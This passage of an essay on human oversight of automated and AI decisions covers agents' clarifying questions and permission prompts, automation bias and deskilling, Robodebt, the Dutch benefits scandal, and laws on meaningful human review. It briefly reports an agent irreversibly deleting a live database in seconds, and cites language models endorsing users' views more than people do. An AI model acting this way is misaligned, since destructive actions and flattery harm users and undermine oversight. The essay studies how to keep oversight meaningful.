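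This is partly unfair to the agents, since people also break rules that nobody has told them about. But some of the restrictions protected passwords and similar files, which a careful employee would probably have asked about before opening. Huang and colleagues estimate that when the restrictions were missing, giving full instructions to every agent that asked for clarification would have raised the success rate only from zero to 3.2%. Since agents with full instructions succeeded about three-quarters of the time, they must have asked in only about 4% of these runs. When the goal was missing, the same calculation gives an increase from 12.5% to 36.6%.

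Newer models may well ask better questions, but part of this problem will remain however capable they become, because a model can't ask about a restriction if nothing in the information it has points to one.

### Tell the agent what a mistake would cost

The person giving an agent a task usually knows more than the agent about what could go wrong. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use, because agents rarely ask about these. They suggest that users then describe the result they want and the information to work from.

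Exact names help more than general descriptions. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be worse than no mention, because agents often guess confidently which file it means. If the instruction doesn't mention a file, the agent may notice that it needs one and ask.

Users can also tell an agent how disruptive an interruption would be. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one test that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer questions, and in another that the user was very busy and should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 266 questions across 300 attempts in the first test and 124 in the second. The extra questions raised its average score for partial progress by about nine percentage points. Whether that gain justifies 142 more interruptions depends on the work. A user could also tell the agent how serious different mistakes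 would be, for example by telling it to ask before it deletes anything but to choose file names itself.

The user also has to be able to answer the system's question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 programming tasks with missing details, considers whether users can supply a detail separately from which details matter most. A shop owner who wants a faster website can say which pages customers complain about, but probably not which database index to rebuild.

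When a mistake is easy to correct, an agent can state its assumption and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, distinguishes stating an assumption from asking a question and from missing the ambiguity. A reader who sees "I assumed you meant sales in Europe" can ask for another version. A similar note from the PocketOS agent would have come too late, because the data was gone in nine seconds.

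The harness also affects how often a model asks questions. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the same small OpenAI model asked questions in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's harness, Codex, but only 10.5% with another harness, OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking easier, perhaps by giving the model a specific tool for it.

A company shouldn't rely on the agent to ask before it takes an action that nobody can undo. Ji and colleagues recommend that the surrounding system block such commands until a person confirms them. They cite Anthropic figures showing that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, so the wording of the request matters. A request to "delete the volume that holds the live customer database and its backups" gives the user the information she needs to refuse, whereas she could easily approve a request to "allow this command" without thinking.

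## Keep the supervising person able to judge

A clearly worded request to delete a database protects a company only if the person reading it still knows what the database is for. Someone who looks after the database herself has that knowledge, but she may lose it after a year of approving an agent's requests instead.

As soon as an automated system takes over a task, the person supervising it stops gathering the information that came with doing the work, such as what a patient mentions while a nurse takes her blood pressure. The supervisor can then lose *situation awareness*, psychologists' term for knowing what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. Over months or years, the supervisor's skill may fade too, making their judgment worse even when they have all the facts.

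### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave the operators with the tasks the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice.

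The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Watching the system more closely doesn't help much. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour, according to Bainbridge. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator will have trouble telling which of its decisions are wrong.

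Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Her paper is mainly an argument with few measurements, but researchers have since tested several parts of it.

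### What AI adds

Forty years later, *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) added five ironies. One of them, that AI is still not very intelligent, is now outdated. Endsley called ChatGPT an excellent mimic, but AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

The other four tend to get worse as AI improves:

- A system that learns has no readable rules and may change with each update, so a supervisor's idea of how it works is often wrong or out of date.
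- People pay less attention to a capable system, and so become worse at making up for its mistakes.
- The system's limits and biases become harder to spot.
- Fluent language hides the signs people use to judge a statement, such as where the information came from and how old it is.

People are also bad at noticing that they have lost track of what is happening. Endsley cites an analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness hardly matched objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, and 45% reported becoming more complacent. Asking supervisors whether they feel in control will therefore reveal little about whether they are.

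Better AI can still make decisions safer overall, even if the reviewer becomes less careful. Suppose software is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, leaving 20 uncaught mistakes in every 1,000 cases. A new version is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of its mistakes, leaving eight. A manager who assumed the reviewer would still catch 80% would have expected two, and may have approved the new version on that basis.

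### When the automation fails

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people doing a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. When the program failed, people who had lost situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively following the program. If so, leaving supervisors part of the decision will help more than telling them to concentrate.

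Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A higher degree of automation (DOA) went with better performance and less work while the system ran properly, and with worse performance when it failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation with DOA was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure.

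The harm seemed greatest when software chose the action rather than only analysing information, although only a few experiments compared the two. Most participants were students doing simplified tasks, so the results may not apply to professionals.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the crews handled failures no worse. Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation, which helped crews follow procedures, never failed in this experiment; the fault was in a valve. In the awareness test, operators had to identify which readings mattered rather than report their current values. Operators also reported feeling more out of touch at higher levels of automation.

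The reply convincingly identifies what the experiment left untested, but it doesn't show that professionals suffer the effect, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. Other evidence from realistic work is mixed. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe reports that performance in a complex control task varied least from person to person when the level of automation was highest. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that only some studies of partly automated cars found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

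### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

During a colonoscopy, the doctor, an endoscopist, uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly used such software performed without it.

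The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The 19 experienced endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the season. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared among most of the endoscopists, so one or two people's bad months probably don't explain it. They also said the fall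 was larger at centres that had started with higher rates. That could mean the best doctors had the most skill to lose, but a centre's rate tends to drop after an unusually good three months anyway.

A larger Norwegian study later found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

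| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced endoscopists | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced group seems to have kept some of its improvement, but the gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. Three of the group's seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so its final figure comes mostly from the other four. The experienced group found no more polyps with AI than without it, so those doctors may never have relied on it.

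The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegians, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A real fall of two to five points would fit both studies, although they measured slightly different things.

AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who trained without it, but the study covered only six endoscopists. An organisation should therefore measure whether its own staff lose skill, rather than assume they will.

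### Missing context and automation bias

A skilled, alert reviewer can still approve a mistake if her screen doesn't show the fact that would reveal it. In the earlier example, five of 100 identical refill requests came from patients whom a hospital had told to stop taking the drug. A physician who has only the software's information can't tell which five, however carefully she reads the requests. If she sees only the software's summary, she may have even less information than the software had.

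She may still spot an error in the software's reasoning, or notice that nothing explains a gap in the dispensing record. But she has to look beyond the screen to find the explanation.

Automation bias is a different failure, in which the reviewer has the evidence in front of her but accepts the system's output anyway. For example, the hospital's letter is open on her screen, but the software has recommended renewal, so she doesn't read to the second page. Endsley argues that people often start from the system's recommendation and then look for information with it in mind, which makes them more likely to confirm it. Crosman (2026) reports in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored staff missing the mistakes of models that are usually right.

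A high approval rate doesn't prove bias. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests, but they may be judging well if nearly all the requests are harmless.

The two failures need different remedies. If software wrongly renewed 100 prescriptions, for example, something on the review screen might reveal the mistake in 60 cases, while only the patient or a hospital could reveal it in the other 40.

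| | Mistakes she could detect | Share she notices | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 60 | 70% | 42 |
| Perfect attention, same screen | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Same attention, full records and a telephone | 90 | 70% | 63 |

In this example, the supervisor does better with ordinary attention and better access to information than with perfect attention to the same screen. AI helped the radiologists only when they also had contextual information, which fits this pattern.

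An organisation can find out which problem it has by adding a few test cases to the queue, with a safeguard so that no wrong decision reaches a real patient. Some should contain a mistake that is visible on the screen, and others a mistake that takes a phone call to discover. Reviewers who miss the first kind need help with attention or bias, while those who miss only the second need better access to information that isn't on the screen. Bainbridge warns that people stop trusting a system they see fail too often, so the tests should be rare and reviewers should learn straight afterwards which cases were tests.

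The organisation can also apply the coin-toss test that Alur and colleagues used on emergency physicians, to see whether a reviewer adds information the system lacks.

### Remedies and their costs

All of the remedies take resources, so they should be used first where mistakes do serious harm. By contrast, people can live with a recommendation for a film they don't like, as Endsley says in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*.

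#### Judge the case before seeing the output

A reviewer who writes down her own decision before seeing the software's can't anchor on it. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Passive processing seems to cause the loss of awareness, and there are signs that people recover better from failures when they still choose the action themselves.

A supervisor who judges cases without seeing the system's output has to repeat its work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. If a review takes two minutes with the output visible and six without, judging all 200 of a day's cases independently would raise the total from 400 minutes to 1,200. Doing so for a random 20 would raise it to 480.

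When her decision differs from the software's, she should find out why before changing hers, because making her own judgement first is a waste of time if she always defers to the software.

#### Give the reviewer access to the person or the scene

Of these remedies, only this one supplies facts the system never received. For refills, it means giving the supervising person a telephone number, the original letters and permission to use both. Bainbridge mentions a similar idea for industrial plants, where engineers suggested wiring the most important displays directly to the process so operators would not depend on the computer for them.

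Software can help by showing what information it used and how reliable it rates each item. Endsley cites two large meta-analyses in which this kind of transparency improved situation awareness. But such a display still omits any information the system never received. It would be more useful if it also listed what the system searched for but did not find, such as a recent kidney test.

Access takes staff time and may intrude on people's privacy. It also doesn't guarantee the right answer, as the remote worker who misjudged the school bus in Austin showed.

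#### Keep deciding some cases by hand

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training for them has to teach general ways of solving problems.

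The Polish study suggests that unaided practice may not be enough. After the software arrived, the 19 endoscopists still did an average of 34 colonoscopies each without it in three months, compared with 42 before, so if their skill really fell, it did so despite regular practice. One possible reason is a lack of feedback, which Bainbridge considers essential for building this kind of knowledge. An endoscopist who misses a polyp usually doesn't find out. A hospital could run recordings of unaided examinations through the software afterwards and show the doctor what she missed.

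Handling cases manually can also lead to worse outcomes for the people affected. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found polyps in about eight more patients per 100 when they used AI, so they would have missed some of those polyps if they had practised without it. The experienced group could have practised without AI with little or no harm to patients.

If an organisation already sends people a random sample of automated cases to check whether they know something the system doesn't, it can use the same cases to give them practice.

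#### Provide enough time and the power to change the result

A physician who reviews 200 renewals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If one patient in ten needs a ten-minute call, the calls alone take 200 minutes, nearly half the day. Hiring a second reviewer is expensive, but the right to call patients is of little use to a physician who has no time to do it.

Some failures develop within seconds, too fast for a person to respond. Bainbridge argues that the system must then respond by itself, and that nobody should build the system if it can't do so reliably and the consequences are unacceptable. If people have a little longer, they can use a well-practised response to stabilise the situation while they work out what is wrong.

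Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that human control is meaningful only if a person's decision changes the outcome. For instance, a diagnostic system must let a physician correct its conclusion, and must then act on the correction. The chapter does not test this principle, but a reviewer who can't change the outcome has no way to prevent a mistake.

Reviewers also need some freedom in how they work. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that most systems function because people adapt to what the designers failed to foresee. They describe anaesthetic teams who reconfigured a new monitor before every operation because otherwise they couldn't follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Insisting on the standard settings would have made patients less safe.

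People given authority will sometimes use it badly, as most of the bail judges did. Taking it away would also prevent their good decisions. Asking them to record a reason is a better safeguard, provided it takes seconds rather than minutes. If approving a case takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of explanation, a tired reviewer will approve it.

### The people around the reviewer

Each of these remedies treats oversight as one person checking one system. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that this overlooks how professionals develop judgement. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that in fields such as radiology, policing and law, expertise develops through dealings with other people. On this view, a reviewer who works alone with the software gradually loses the judgement she needs to review it.

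She may lose touch with her colleagues first. A physician who is unsure about a refill might once have asked the doctor in the next room, but a confident score on the screen makes asking seem unnecessary. Asking a chatbot is a poor substitute. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them.

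Reviewers also need contact with developers. A reviewer who can't change the software may correct the same mistake every week, while the developer who could fix it never hears about it. A monthly meeting to discuss a dozen rejected cases would take a few hours and might help the developer fix the cause.

Banks offers a sociological argument, but no evidence that closer relationships lead reviewers to catch more errors. Colleagues can also share a blind spot, like the loan officers who all read "household" the same way. Still, the argument fits the refill example, where different people may know the missing facts. The receptionist may know that a patient has moved in with her daughter, and the pharmacist may know that she has stopped collecting one of her drugs. The patient knows that the hospital told her to stop taking the tablets, and she can correct the mistake if the clinic tells her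 what the software decided and gives her someone to ring.

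## Meet the duty to consider each person's circumstances

A patient who can phone the clinic can tell staff what its software missed. When a public agency reclaims someone's benefit, or an employer dismisses them, they may have a legal right to point out what the system missed. Some laws require officials to consider individual circumstances, and others entitle people to have a person involved in the decision. The laws differ on whether that person must know the case or only approve the system's output.

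### What officials do with discretion

*Discretion* is the freedom a law leaves to the person applying it. The political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote in 1980 about "street-level bureaucrats", public employees such as welfare workers and police officers who deal directly with citizens and have a lot of discretion. The people who write general rules can't foresee everyone the rules will affect, so these workers decide whether a rule applies to the person in front of them and how strictly to apply it.

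*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies automated this kind of work. Officials who awarded student grants once knew most of their applicants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. The grants agency brought in computers in the mid-1960s, and each step it automated forced it to standardise the steps before. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. From 1986 they typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

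Speeding fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate, a computer sent out a fixed fine, and proof of a missing sign no longer made any difference.

Discretion in these agencies moved to the people who designed the systems, because somebody still had to decide what the vague terms in the law meant. The designers of the grants system, for example, had to turn the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm. Their interpretation applied to every student, not just to one official's cases, and a court later rejected it.

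The designers also make their choices before meeting anyone affected, though they may have more time to think than an official with a queue at her window. Bovens and Zouridis add that this design work amounts to drafting rules, so parliament should be able to check it.

### When uniform rules are fairer

The old grants office was not always fair. Its officials gave one girl less than a boy would have received because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Software that cannot see how students arrive would not refuse a grant to one who came in a borrowed car.

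Schmidt and Scott (2021) argue in *Regulatory discretion* that people with discretion may apply rules unequally. The bail judges who gave weight to race are a modern example. Uniform rules also let people know in advance what they are entitled to, and make it easier to show that an agency has got a case wrong.

Groothuis and Svensson (2000), cited by Bovens and Zouridis, found that the legal quality of decisions in comparable agencies rose sharply when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the software supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. An official who mostly clicks "accept" may therefore make worse decisions than either a fully automated system or an official who does the work herself.

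But a rigid rule can be arbitrary too. A driver who speeds where the sign is missing pays the same fine as one who ignores a sign in plain view. Lawmakers have to decide which differences between people should count, and an agency then has to make sure somebody can notice them.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian benefits for people of working age depend on what they earn each fortnight. The government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015, did not account for this. According to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the scheme took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly income they had reported. If the figures differed, the system automatically raised a debt.

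Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Two people claim it for the second half of the year and report no earnings. One worked only in the first half and then lost her job. The other worked all year and concealed his wages.

| | Lost her job | Concealed his wages |
|---|---|---|
| Earned per fortnight, first 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
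| Earned per fortnight while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit actually due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Real overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt calculated from the average | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer for the man and a false debt of A$5,850 for the woman. The tax record doesn't show when they earned the money, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially at risk of false debts because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

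The missing fact was usually written down, on a payslip or in an employer's payroll. Before 2015, a mismatch with the tax records only started an investigation. Staff picked out the cases that most needed review, about 20,000 a year. They asked each person to explain the difference, could require the employer to supply payroll records, and then judged whether the evidence showed a debt. They sometimes averaged a person's income, but usually as a last resort.

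Robodebt removed those checks. By late 2016 the department was starting as many as 20,000 reviews a week. It stopped routinely asking employers for records and told people to go online and prove their earnings, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the system used the average.

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry, described income averaging, "without other evidence", as a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Her inquiry found that the scheme also broke the legal rules for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

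Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, saw the inquiry's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Whether this would have helped depends on what the human could do. An official who saw only the yearly income, the average and the reported earnings would have found the arithmetic correct and approved both debts. To help the woman who lost her job, the official would have needed her payslips, or the time and authority to get them.

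Even good reviewers could not have fixed the Robodebt scheme case by case, because its income averaging rule was unlawful. Numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme noted that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not stop basing debts on averages alone until November 2019.

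### The Dutch benefits scandal had plenty of people in it

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that keeping officials involved is not enough. The tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance, and for years it reclaimed the whole amount if parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A family that had received €12,000 but could not account for €200 of its own contribution might have to repay all €12,000. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, many of whom had debts they had no hope of repaying.

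Software contributed to this by scoring applications for risk, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Officials then examined the high-scoring applications by hand, without being told why the software had selected them. But people made many of the harmful decisions. Investigators who suspected a childcare agency of fraud stopped payments to all the parents who used it. Officials refused payment plans to parents they labelled as deliberately or grossly negligent. In 2017 one of the administration's legal advisers warned that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents, but her managers did not follow her advice.

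Officials who opened the file could see that the missing €200 was a small part of the total. They believed the law gave them no choice, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it ruled that they could consider the consequences for the family. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration, and the government resigned in January 2021.

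Automation in Australia removed the staff who might have found the missing fact. Dutch officials often had the fact but lacked the power or willingness to act on it, while they had wide freedom to act on suspicion. An agency that wants to treat people as individuals therefore has to consider which decisions its staff have discretion over, as well as how much discretion they have.

### What the law requires of the human

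#### An open mind about exceptions

English law has long forbidden public bodies from *fettering* their discretion, which means applying a policy so rigidly that they never consider an exception. In the leading case, the Board of Trade could give firms grants towards new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed the policy on condition that officials remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

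Software that rejected every item under £25 and gave firms no way to argue their case would probably break this rule. Software that applied the policy to ordinary claims and sent unusual arguments to an official could comply, as long as she was free to make an exception. She would not have to know every case, but if somebody raised the facts of a case, she would have to consider them and not just approve the software's output.

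The duty protects people only where the law leaves a choice. Lawmakers can remove the duty by removing the discretion, as the Dutch did when they replaced individual judgement on traffic offences with fixed fines. Breach of the duty also would not have been the main objection to Robodebt, because Australian law already fixed how to calculate income and the scheme calculated it wrongly.

#### Europe's Article 22 and the credit score

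Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

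The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could add a clerk who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so it still counts as one when a bank employee signs off at the end.

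The judgment didn't settle what a human reviewer must know. Guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 goes further, calling for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. That rules out simply approving the automated decision, but a reviewer could read everything on file and still miss a fact that nobody recorded.

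In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for using software to block drivers' accounts without meaningful human involvement, and for failing to tell drivers that it did so. According to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), the case began with 171 French drivers. Software suspended drivers it suspected of fraud and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber is appealing. It says that people are involved in these decisions today and that drivers can challenge them.

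Hennis, who writes for a training company, suggests that a reviewer should be able to see why the software flagged a driver, not just that a score crossed a threshold. This is sensible, and the driver's own account would often add more. For instance, low ratings might follow a month of roadworks, which would not appear in the software's reasons.

#### Britain's Article 22C

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The old general restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use specially protected information, such as health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, an organisation may rely on software alone if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell the person about the decision and let her make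 representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

While the bill was before parliament, the Liberal Democrat peer Clement-Jones (2025) objected that it makes individuals enforce their rights, when companies should have to show why automation is permissible. This is a serious weakness for people who are ill, frightened or unaware that software made the decision. But the right to make representations lets people supply information that an approving official could never add. The woman who lost her job could send in her payslips, and an official who refused to read them would hardly be giving her a chance to contest the debt.

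Article 22C therefore requires a person who can learn about the case, but only after the decision and usually only on request. It doesn't specify what that person must know beforehand. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* notes that ministers also gain the power to define by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful, so the standard could change.

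*Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report for London's councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes between human review before a decision, which under these rules helps determine whether the decision is solely automated, and review afterwards, which is one of the safeguards. A council that has an official review cases before they are decided may fall outside Article 22C, and its residents may then lose the right to a review afterwards. The council should keep evidence that the official really influences decisions, such as the additional facts she obtained and the outcomes she changed.

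#### A stricter test from Parliament

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls existing protection "patchy and confused" and asks the government for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee heard evidence of systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

The committee also concluded, as quoted in *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the permission, power and time to act on that view.

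Of the tests here, this one comes closest to requiring someone who knows the case, but it is still only a recommendation. It may also require more than people can do, because reviewers easily start from a system's answer. Crick cites a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight, in which Green argues that such policies often assume people can do checks that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

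#### California's rule on dismissal

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, will bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use any output the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

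The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), allows the reviewer to corroborate the decision with the data that produced the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files or witness interviews. Because of the word "or", she apparently doesn't have to look at anything the system didn't use.

*SB 947* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. Suppose an employer wants to dismiss a driver because such a system recorded six episodes of dangerous driving. A reviewer who checks only the log will find six episodes and may think they confirm the system's output. If she watches the video or asks the driver, she may find that other motorists caused four of them.

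In June 2026 the bill would have required the reviewer to investigate independently, according to the same committee analysis. The legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill. Successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that the legislature also removed workers' right to sue under the law, narrowed "worker" to "employee" and cut most references to "deactivation", the blocking of a worker's account. Many drivers like those who complained about Uber would therefore probably get no protection.

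The law still has some force, though the penalty is only $500 per violation. In a dispute, the employer must show that it either followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. If it did rely primarily on the system to dismiss an employee, it must tell her so, name someone she can contact and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the system used.

*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) compares the new duty in SB 947 with Amazon's position in 2019, when the company said supervisors could override a system that generated warnings and dismissals for slow warehouse work. SB 947 goes further because it requires a person to check each decision, rather than just allowing them to step in. But someone who knows only what the system recorded can still meet the minimum requirement.

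### Design a review that can change the result

An organisation that aims only for the legal minimum may end up with a reviewer who does little except delay decisions. It can meet the tests together more easily if it first identifies the facts that could change a decision, then works out how those facts would reach someone with the power to act.

For the van driver, that means sending the reviewer the video and the driver's explanation before the dismissal takes effect. For a suspected benefit debt, it means getting the payroll records before asking the claimant to repay anything. If software can collect and read those records accurately, an official may not need to see every case. Claimants should still be able to reach an official, since payroll records can be wrong and don't show hardship.

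Bovens and Zouridis propose several safeguards that an agency can set up around its software:

- A *hardship clause* allows officials to depart from a rule when the result would be plainly unjust. The Dutch benefits law gained one only in 2020, after the damage was done.
- Panels of the people affected can test the system. A panel with a few students and casual workers would have had a good chance of spotting that Robodebt assumed steady earnings.
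- Publishing the forms and decision rules lets outsiders check how designers have interpreted the law. Where publication would help people cheat, as with some fraud checks, an independent auditor can examine them instead.

A hardship clause also brings back some of the risk of favouritism. Officials should record why they made each exception, so that colleagues can treat similar cases alike and the agency can see whether some groups get more exceptions than others.

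The people who write the rules need to see those reasons too. If software issues 1,000 false debts for the same reason and only 5% of the people appeal, 950 people will still have a false debt even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly. When appeals keep succeeding on the same ground, the agency should stop issuing those decisions and reopen the earlier ones, including those that nobody challenged.

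## Name who is responsible and check the decisions afterwards

An agency can stop a run of bad decisions only if somebody has the job of noticing them and the authority to act. After a handover there may be no such person. The officials who used to make the decisions have moved to other work, the developers have delivered the software, and the manager who approved it may never have looked at a case.

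### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose software renews a blood-pressure drug that a hospital had told a patient to stop taking, and she faints and breaks her hip. People who ask who is responsible may mean quite different things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four kinds of responsibility:

| Kind | Question | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Who or what contributed to the harm? | The software, the manager who left hospital letters out of its inputs, and the pharmacist who dispensed the tablets |
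| Role | Whose job was it to prevent the harm? | Whoever had the task of checking hospital letters, if anyone did |
| Legal | Who must pay compensation or face punishment? | Usually someone who owed the patient a duty of care and breached it |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Someone who could have acted differently, could have foreseen the harm, and took less care than she should have |

Software can be given tasks and can cause harm, but no legal system treats it as a person, and most philosophers don't regard it as a moral agent.

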